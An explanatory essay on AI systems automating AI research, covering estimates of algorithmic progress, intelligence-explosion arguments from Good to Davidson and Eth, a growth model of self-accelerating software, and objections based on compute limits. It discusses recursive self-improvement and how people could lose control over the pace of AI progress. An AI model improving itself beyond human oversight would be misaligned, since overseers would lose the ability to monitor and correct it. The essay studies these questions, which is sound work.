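# Automating the design of AI algorithms, and human control over the pace of AI progress

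## What an AI algorithm is, and why human researchers set the pace of finding one

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts until the model does some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. Developers can get a better model by using more computing power to adjust the parameters, giving the model more or better data to learn from, or improving the algorithms by which it learns. Chip factories and data centres supply the computing power, and most of the data comes from text and other records that people have produced. Algorithms come from research, and until recently human researchers found nearly all of them. So the speed of AI progress depended in part on how fast people could think of ideas and test them.

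AI systems now do a growing share of that research. If they did all of it, progress might become much faster, or a shortage of something other than researchers might limit it. People might also lose some of their control over the pace, meaning their ability to see how fast AI is advancing, decide to slow or stop it, and enforce that decision.

### What counts as a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm is the whole procedure developers use to build and train a model. It includes the architecture (how the parts of the model connect), the training objective (the score that training tries to improve), the update rule (how each error changes the parameters) and the use of data (which examples, and how many). A change to the algorithm can be large or small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) count both a new architecture and a new schedule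 for how quickly the parameters move during training as changes of algorithm.

The best-known change of this kind is from LSTM networks to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. By the end of a long page, the summary has lost much of the beginning, and the computer cannot start on word 500 until it has finished word 499. The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, instead compares each word directly with the earlier ones and learns which of them matter. In training, it does this for all the words of a passage at once, which suits chips built to do many calculations in parallel. Researchers could therefore train a better model with the same chips and the same text.

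Researchers disagree about how much better the Transformer is. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted a statistical model to 230 language models and estimated that the Transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. On a logarithmic scale, that was a fifth of all the gains from algorithms over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network from scratch and found that the saving grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, it made up 72% of the gains they could account for, again on a logarithmic scale. That is a very long extrapolation, because their largest models had only 29 million parameters. On either estimate, though, the Transformer saved far more than most of the other changes they tested, which each saved less than a factor of two.

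### Effective compute and the speed of software progress

If a new algorithm reaches the same capability as an old one with a quarter of the computing power, adopting it helps a developer as much as buying four times as many chips. Researchers therefore use the term effective compute for the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress. Software progress means improvements in algorithms and data that let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. If a company trains its next model with three times the hardware and four times the efficiency, its effective compute grows twelvefold.

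Hardware progress is fairly easy to measure. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Software progress is much harder to measure. Ho, writing in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, guesses that efficiency improves by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and says the guess could easily change. Combining that interval with the hardware estimate implies that effective compute grows by a factor of between 8 and 200 a year, a very wide range for a quantity that many forecasts depend on.

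The range is so wide because the data are limited. An estimate requires three facts about each model: how much computing power was used to train it, how capable it is, and when it came out. Companies often keep the first secret, and the usual tests of capability stop being useful once models score near the top. One method is to pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the computing power needed to reach it falls. With only a few models to compare, this can give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the computing power in training. If that rate continued for twelve months, efficiency would improve by a factor of more than 200 million.

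More elaborate statistical methods add their own assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper, which estimated growth of 3 times a year, assumed that every company's software was equally good at any given date. That is false, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper's figure, or much faster. Nearly all the estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model on tasks and feedback, because companies publish little about it.

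Several estimates are close to a factor of 3 or 4 a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against taking comfort from this agreement. Of three such estimates it examines, two concern the cost of training a model and one concerns the cost of running it, so their agreement is largely a coincidence.

There is stronger evidence for rapid progress of some kind. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3 had years earlier, but it does far better on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. Epoch AI estimates a 2- to 5-fold improvement per year from comparisons like this. It seems safe to say that the yearly improvement is several-fold, but not to give a more exact figure.

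### How much of it is data

If training became 10 times more efficient each year, it would be a million times more efficient after six years. Yet GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have rather similar architectures. Beren Millidge proposed in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the gains came mostly from data, as developers moved from training on raw web pages to training on text that they had filtered heavily or had other models write.

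Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested a version of this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12.0-fold, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. That ratio may not hold for the largest models, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may do better with a bigger, messier collection. Patel and Han also think that model research helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a measure of efficiency does not capture.

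Part of the apparent gain from data may also come from leaving some compute out of the count. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's ability with about 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the large model.

The split between data and recipes matters less than one might expect for who sets the pace, because better data also comes from research. Somebody has to think of a better text filter, try it and compare the resulting models. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could do this sort of work simply by testing. If he is right, work on data, which accounts for the larger part of past progress, may also be easier to automate.

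### The research loop

Most AI research follows the same loop. For example, a team's model might cost too much to run on long documents. The last column of the table draws on the *Technical primer*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026. An AI agent here is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, running code and using tools.

| Step | In the example | Who does it in late 2026 |
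|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Long documents cost too much | People |
| Propose an idea | Let each word look back at only the nearest few thousand words | People, and AI systems in some projects |
| Write the code | Rewrite the part of the model that looks back | Increasingly AI agents |
| Run the experiment | Train small models with and without the change | Increasingly AI agents |
| Interpret the result | Work out whether the saving is real and what ability it cost | People judge which results to pursue |
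| Decide what to scale up | Build the change into the next large model, or drop it | People |

People have kept the steps where it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one. Interpreting results is one of them. For years researchers believed that a simple update rule called SGD was inherently worse for training Transformers than a newer one called Adam. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work in which the difference almost disappears with the right settings. The earlier experiments had run correctly, but people had drawn too strong a conclusion from them. Scaling up is riskier still, since a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the large run is expensive.

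The skill involved is research judgement, which researchers call research taste. It is the ability to choose problems and experiments and to judge which results to trust. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that models of automation usually divide AI research into this skill and software engineering. They find clearer evidence of fast improvement in software engineering than in research judgement.

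Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested the whole loop at once by asking AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and that the models had never seen. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. A single technique is weak evidence of how agents would do on others, but the result fits the table. Agents that can write and run experiments do not yet reliably find ideas worth testing.

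### Degrees of automation

AI R&D automation means handing over some or all AI research and engineering work to AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts, uses the term for any use of AI that accelerates AI research, so using a coding assistant already counts. In full automation, AI systems run the entire process. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

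Recursive self-improvement is the loop that could follow, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which in turn develop better ones, with little or no human work. The early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 of an "intelligence explosion". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people disagree about how long it would last. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), researchers' predictions of when AI would take over all of their tasks ranged from years to centuries.

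### The human-bottleneck argument

The reason for expecting people to go on setting the pace can be put as an argument:

1. AI progress needs new algorithms.
2. People must find those algorithms, or at least approve them.
3. Human research labour grows slowly.
4. So the pace of AI progress stays tied to people.

The first premise is a little too strong. Without new algorithms, the company in the earlier example would still have had three times the effective compute from its hardware, though it would have missed the other factor of four. The argument can show only that people limit the part of progress that comes from software, which is a large part on most of the estimates above.

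The third premise is true of human beings, since it takes years to train a good researcher, but it is no longer true of research labour in general. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, whereas in June the agents' effort was still below the human total. A day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a researcher's, so the ratio does not mean that research goes three or four times as fast. But its rise since June shows how quickly agent labour can grow, and that the slow growth in the supply of human researchers matters only as long as the second premise holds.

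That premise contains two claims, and one could be false while the other is true. For example, if agents found every new algorithm but people still had to approve each one, the pace would depend on how quickly people could check them.

People who think human judgement will remain the limit defend the second premise, and Toner and colleagues describe two ways it could hold. In one, AI takes over coding and experiments but cannot come up with new research programmes, so the work left to people limits the overall speed. This follows from Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. In the other, each round of automation uncovers new kinds of work that only people can do. Progress might then be very fast, but people would still be essential to it.

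Those who stress computing power and data can give up the second premise and still object to the first, because it omits the chips needed to test an algorithm and the data needed to train the model. If agents replaced every researcher, the pace would depend on hardware and data instead of people. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the data half of this objection and concludes that a shortage would slow an explosion without preventing it.

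The view that automated research would speed itself up contradicts both parts of the second premise. On this view, AI systems would learn to find algorithms and to judge them, and each improvement would make the next generation better at both. Toner and colleagues sketch a version in which AI at first makes research perhaps 20% more productive, then ten times, a hundred times and a thousand times as productive, as the tasks that were bottlenecks become automatable. On this view, people choose the problems and approve the results in 2026 only because the models are not yet good enough to do so, and later models will beat the 15% that Owen and Bye measured.

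## The case that automated research would speed itself up

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published the original argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought that somebody would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge quotes this forecast in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*.

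Good never explained how a machine would find new algorithms. He assumed it could by defining it as a machine that surpasses people at everything, which includes computer science. But even a machine that can design a better machine need not start an explosion, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. If every step brought half the gain of the step before, the total gain would never exceed twice that of the first step. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and people who have worked on the argument since have mostly asked whether his certainty was justified.

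### What an AI gets back from improving itself

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turns this gap into a question about returns. He asks how much intelligence an AI gains when it spends some of its intelligence on improving itself, and whether it can reinvest the gain. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction levels off if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1.

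Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough for a k of 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each round takes as well as how much each round increases the output. Nobody knew either number for AI.

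Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns on reinvestment are poor. On many problems in computer science, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that reinvested its gains would soon stop gaining much. In an "intelligence combustion", AI research behaves like the world economy, which has long reinvested its discoveries and grown roughly exponentially. AI would raise the growth rate gradually, and people would have some chance to react. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are high and each round of improvement is short.

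He favoured the explosion, and much of his evidence came from human evolution. He argued that brains did not become drastically harder to improve as they got better, because it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this greatly oversimplifies the argument. Even the fuller version is indirect evidence, because it concerns how natural selection improved brains, not how much work it takes to find a better learning algorithm.

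Yudkowsky was more specific than Good about what the machine must be able to do. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, through trial and error over an enormous number of organisms. Human engineers try far fewer designs but choose them far better. An AI might fall between the two, generating worse ideas than a computer scientist but many more of them. It could also use each improvement immediately in its next search, which natural selection could not do.

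But an AI may need to be as good as a computer scientist before it can usefully redesign AI. Mice trying to redesign mice would probably do no better than chance, and an AI below that level might be in the same position. People would then have to find the algorithms until AI reached it. If less able AIs can help, automated research could start with one that is worse at computer science than people are. Yudkowsky thought that an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in parallel, would start an intelligence explosion if anything could. His median guess for the starting point was somewhere between a slightly better search program and this fast von Neumann. Good had assumed a machine that surpasses people at everything, which Yudkowsky thought was much more than an explosion would need.

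In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that the speed at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. At first people supply the effort. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so optimisation power grows as the system improves. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance grows just as fast. Bostrom gave reasons to think that recalcitrance might be low when it mattered, but had no measurements of it.

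### Takeoff without a sudden jump

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that AI takeoff would be slow, meaning that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. That would still be much faster than any growth on record. He reasoned that people usually build a worse version of a thing before a better one, and that a slightly worse AI would already be extremely useful. By the same reasoning, he expected an AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come before one that was great at it. Machines would then take over the search for algorithms gradually, in a world that AI had already changed a great deal.

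Yudkowsky went through this case line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that the mediocre system would come first but thought it might come only a month, or even an hour, earlier. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, which looks almost the same with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 as with one of 1.001, although the chain reaction dies out in the first case and grows in the second. He also doubted that the earlier systems would noticeably raise economic output, because he expected regulation and slow adoption to keep them out of most of the economy until much stronger ones arrived.

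Five years after Christiano's post, Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimated how quickly this kind of gradual takeoff would happen. In its model, capabilities rise continuously as developers use more training compute and work on better algorithms, and no single breakthrough turns AI into a researcher. Davidson still expected a fast takeoff, with about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected clearly superhuman AI less than a year after that. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

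By this stage the two camps disagreed less about whether AI would speed up its own development than about how much warning people would get. To settle that, they needed a model that included a measurable quantity.

### A model of the feedback loop

Davidson and Daniel Eth set out such a model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They hold the stock of chips fixed to test whether better software alone could drive the process. If it could, chip factories and power stations would not necessarily limit the pace.

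In a toy version of the argument, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of its software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and the doubling after that is faster still. But if the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, they last three months and four and a half months. Because the workforce doubles each time, research speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

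The full model puts this into an equation. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. A doubles when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or when the researchers improve by enough to get twice as much done. Let R be the research effort going into software. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, it is lower. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the same research effort produces a growth rate 2^β times lower than before.

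While people do the research, R grows slowly. If it grows at a steady rate, A's growth rate settles where the two effects cancel and A^β rises as fast as R^λ. Software then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort, a ratio called the returns to research, or r. If r is 2 and the research workforce takes six years to double, software doubles every three years. In the long run, software can grow only r times as fast as the supply of researchers, which is the human-bottleneck argument in algebraic form.

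Once AI does all the research, the supply of researchers depends on the software. The same chips can do twice as much research after each doubling of A, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

with a different constant. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. If they are equal, software grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Since r is λ/β, the dividing line is an r of 1.

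In Bostrom's terms, R^λ is the optimisation power and A^β the recalcitrance. The threshold differs from Yudkowsky's. A reactor with a steady k above 1 doubles its output at regular intervals, which happens in this model when r is exactly 1. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

### Working the numbers

Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes three months. If β is 0.7 (r is about 1.4), each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before, so the second takes about 2.4 months. If β is 1.3 (r is about 0.8), each takes 1.23 times as long, so the second takes about 3.7 months.

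| Doublings | Software level, compared with the start | Months elapsed, β = 0.7 | Months elapsed, β = 1 | Months elapsed, β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 times | 10 | 15 | 24 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 14 | 30 | 91 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 15.7 | 60 | 818 |

With β at 0.7, the total time is 3 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), which converges on about 16 months. Any number of doublings fits into that time, so the equation implies infinitely good software by the end of it. That is impossible, so something must end the process first. Forethought points to physical limits. Signals take time to cross a chip, and a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different algorithms, one of which must be the best. As software approached such limits, r would fall.

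Where those limits lie hardly affects the timing, but it makes an enormous difference to how advanced software would eventually become. In the example, software reaches a thousand times its starting level in 14 months and a million times in less than two months more. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes an estimate of how far away the limits are. The author asked people how AI could become more efficient than the human brain, and by how much, and then had others review the answers. In a comment he called these estimates especially speculative. He agreed with a critic that his simulations should have allowed a much wider range, which would have put more probability on very dramatic explosions. There is currently no useful upper bound on how much software could improve.

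The example also bears on the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Unlike a reactor with a k just under 1, which levels off, software with an r just under 1 keeps improving and only gradually slows down. If the first doubling still takes three months, a thousandfold improvement takes 31 months with r at 0.99 and 29 months with r at 1.01. Improvement eventually heads towards infinity in the second case and grows ever more slowly in the first, but nobody living through the first two years could tell the two apart. So r passing 1 would not by itself produce the jump that Yudkowsky expected. A jump would have to come from something else, such as AI becoming able to do the last few research tasks all at once.

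For the same reason, a fizzle could still be very fast. Forethought considers a case in which r is only 0.7 but the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. Forethought roughly estimates that this was comparable to the yearly gains of the best AI systems from better software and more hardware combined. In a more extreme case, with an r of 0.9 and a first doubling of three days, the first year would bring about five years of progress at the 2025 rate, the second a year and a half, and the third about one. People trying to keep control over the pace would have to get through that first year whether r was above or below 1.

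### How many automated researchers there could be

Besides r, the outcome depends on how fast AI is progressing when it takes over the research, which depends on how many automated researchers the available chips can run. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can run many copies on the same chips. In early 2025, Forethought estimated that the developer of a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. It guessed that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people in the world did research on AI software, most of them far from the frontier.

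However, one copy of an AI may not do as much work as one researcher. Models do better on hard problems when they have longer to think, and the first AI able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Davidson and Eth expect this to be temporary, since the cost of running an AI of a given ability keeps falling. They also point out that AI would by then be far better than people at many parts of the job, even if it only just matched them at the hardest part.

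Their point about partial automation seems to deserve more attention than the headcount. If AI could do 95% of the tasks, human researchers could all move to the remaining 5%, which would then get about 20 times as much human effort as before. Much of the speed-up could therefore come before full automation.

Davidson and Eth estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. Their ballpark guess is that the extra researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two. That would make progress three to six times as fast, which is surprisingly modest. If progress sped up in proportion to research effort (λ = 1), a hundred times as much effort would make it a hundred times as fast.

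If a hundredfold increase in effort sped progress up only fourfold, λ would be about 0.3. For a given r, a lower λ brings every path closer to steady exponential growth. In the worked example, with r still at 1.4 but λ at 0.3, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and the sixteen months become about fifty. Progress would still accelerate, but people would have about four years to respond. Davidson and Eth expect automated researchers to get in each other's way less than people do, since they can share what they know directly, so λ might rise after automation, though nobody has measured λ for automated researchers.

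### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r for human research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did this for several fields, and Forethought bases its case on their figures.

| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Computing power needed to train image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
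| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Amount of experience needed to learn a task | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | Efficiency of chess programs | 0.8 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | Efficiency of solvers | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | Efficiency of solvers | 1.1 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but not by enough to be conclusive. For computer vision, which Davidson and Eth consider the most relevant of the five to leading AI systems, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. That range leaves out some of the uncertainty, because the estimate measures effort by the number of researchers in the field, and the average researcher may have become better or worse over the decade. The estimate also measures the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the feedback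 loop depends on the computing power needed to run one, which determines how many automated researchers the available chips can support.

Progress that makes systems more capable, and not just cheaper, would raise r. Davidson and Eth think such progress may matter more than efficiency gains, and their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed, because researchers cannot run many more experiments without more chips. Since the lower range extends well above and below 1, it supports their conclusion that software alone could plausibly cause an explosion, but it is also consistent with expecting a fizzle.

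Writing for Epoch AI, Ho has since given reasons to move the estimates in both directions. The estimates were based on software improving threefold a year, while his best guess is now tenfold. Tenfold is 3.3 doublings a year and threefold is 1.6, so on the simple ratio r would roughly double, though Ho puts the increase higher, at several-fold. In the other direction, the estimates attribute all the progress to researchers, when some of it came from larger training runs. For example, the Transformer's extra advantage in large runs appeared only because companies bought more chips. More researchers with the same chips would not produce that part of the progress.

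Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before he studied the question, though he does not rule it out. He puts about a 15% chance on something as extreme as a hundred-thousandfold improvement in software within a year. His second correction, for the limits from computing power, is much harder to quantify than his first, so his overall judgement depends heavily on how strong he thinks those limits are. This correction also applies less to gains from better data, which may account for most past progress and may not need larger training runs.

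### The objection that ideas get harder to find

Economists have good evidence that research yields less as a field matures. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites this pattern as one reason to doubt that self-improving AI would keep accelerating. He argues that the easy discoveries come first, so each generation of AI would face harder problems than the one before. He adds that a claim as strong as Good's needs equally strong evidence.

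The model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and β measures how quickly this happens. An r of 1.4 with λ at 1 means that each doubling of software takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last. Progress still speeds up, because the research workforce has doubled in the meantime. To rule out an explosion, a critic has to show that each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last.

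Over the four decades or so that Bloom and colleagues studied, the density of chips doubled about 20 times, while the research effort doubled a little over four times. That makes r about 5. Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet this r would be ample for an explosion if chips had been doing the research. The same study's figures for the whole US economy imply an r of only about a third, at which progress would fizzle out. Diminishing returns are nearly universal, but their steepness varies enormously between fields, so only evidence about AI software can show which case it resembles.

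This reply does not fully answer Thorstad's objection. The model treats r as constant, but r might fall as the best ideas run out. Forethought defends the assumption by pointing to transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of total production, for decades and across several orders of magnitude. But that pattern relates cost to production, and only loosely relates progress to research. Davidson and Eth say this part of their model is among the more likely to contain a mistake that would overturn their conclusion.

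The effect of a falling r depends on when it falls. In the worked example with β at 0.7, if r dropped below 1 after two doublings, software would be only four times better when progress began to slow. If it dropped after ten, software would already be a thousand times better, so the slowdown would offer little reassurance. At a threefold to tenfold improvement a year, researchers took language-model software through 9 to 20 doublings in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. That suggests ideas in this field do not run out after two or three doublings. But those researchers had more colleagues and more chips every year, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without the extra chips.

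## The case that computing power, data and coordination would limit the speed-up

To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train models with and without it and compare the results, which takes chips. Automated researchers might choose better experiments and waste less computing power. But a company that went from a thousand researchers to a million would still have the same chips. Once every chip was busy with a well-chosen experiment, most of the million would be waiting for results. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance would take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow until somebody built more chips.

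The growth model behind the case for an explosion treats research effort as a single quantity that rises with the number of researchers. Economists represent the objection by splitting research effort into labour and computing power and asking how well one can replace the other.

### A ceiling on what labour can do

The usual formula is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour (human or automated) and Y is the pace of research they produce together. The weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, reflects how much computing power contributes. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable and Y is simply a weighted sum. The lower ρ is, the more the scarcer input holds back the result. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution instead, written σ (sigma), which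 equals 1/(1−ρ).

If ρ is negative and labour grows without limit while the chips stay the same, L^ρ shrinks towards zero. Y then approaches (αK^ρ)^(1/ρ), which equals α^(1/ρ) × K, and no amount of labour can push it above that limit. The table sets α at 0.5 and starts with K and L both at 1, so Y also starts at 1.

| ρ | σ | Speed-up from 10 times the labour | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
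|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 times | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | None |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Those values imply a ceiling of about 2 to 100 times today's pace. An earlier Epoch AI post used a value of −0.4 from US manufacturing and argued that an explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient.

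The ceiling also depends on the weight α. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 drops from 32 times to under 8. Automated researchers also run on chips, so on fixed hardware each one leaves less computing power for experiments.

Experience so far provides little evidence about ρ. Across the whole table, ten times as much labour speeds research up by a factor of between 1.8 and 3.2, so a company that had made that increase could hardly tell whether the speed-up had a ceiling of 6 or no ceiling.

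### What AI companies' spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, and computing power prices and usage. When computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu measured this response as σ, the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power.

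The first version of the estimate gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, computing power and labour replace each other easily, and there is no ceiling. For the second version, Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so they replaced computing power with the number of such experiments a company could run. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

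The two versions disagree because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as they would if it could replace people. But training runs grew so fast that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if experiments were essential.

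Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was a third of training computing power for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant, so the second estimate has to rely on changes in staff numbers and prices. The headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. With an α of 0.5, that would put the ceiling at roughly 300 times today's pace.

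Much depends on whether the true σ is above or below 1. Whitfill and Wu show that if it is below 1, software progress could explode without more chips only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, and quickly enough for even a fixed number of human researchers to set off an explosion. They find that fairly implausible.

Later work has not produced better data. In a 2025 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill considered the middle case, in which ρ is 0. In this case the pace of research has no ceiling, but extra labour achieves less if computing power does not grow with it. They guessed that leading companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power. The pace of research then rises only with the cube root of labour, so a thousand times the labour makes research ten times as fast. This divides every estimate of r, the returns to research, by three,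 which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below the threshold of 1. Davidson and Eth had only halved their range for r to allow for fixed hardware.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) considered the feedback loop as a whole. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising. The calculation does not show how much of the shortfall is due to a lack of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents another growth model that leaves out experiments, but acknowledges that they could be a bottleneck.

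### Algorithms that need large training runs

Chips may also limit the speed-up because some algorithms save more computing power in larger training runs. The benefit of those algorithms grows only as companies buy more hardware.

The Transformer is the main example. Gundlach and colleagues found that it needed 6.3 times less computing power than an LSTM to predict text equally well at about 10^15 operations, a tiny training run, and 26 times less at about 3×10^16. Their fitted curves imply that the Transformer's advantage multiplies by about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the size of its training run. By contrast, the improvements to the Transformer since 2017 that they tested together reduced the computing power needed by roughly the same factor at every size they tried.

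Their other example is a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. A rule from 2020 put most of any extra budget into the model. A 2022 correction, named after the Chinchilla model, increased model size and text in equal proportion. For training runs of around 10^20 operations, the choice makes little difference, but in the largest runs of 2025 the old rule would waste nearly nine-tenths of the computing power. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 91% of the gains they could account for between 2017 and 2025, measured on a logarithmic scale, to Chinchilla and the Transformer together.

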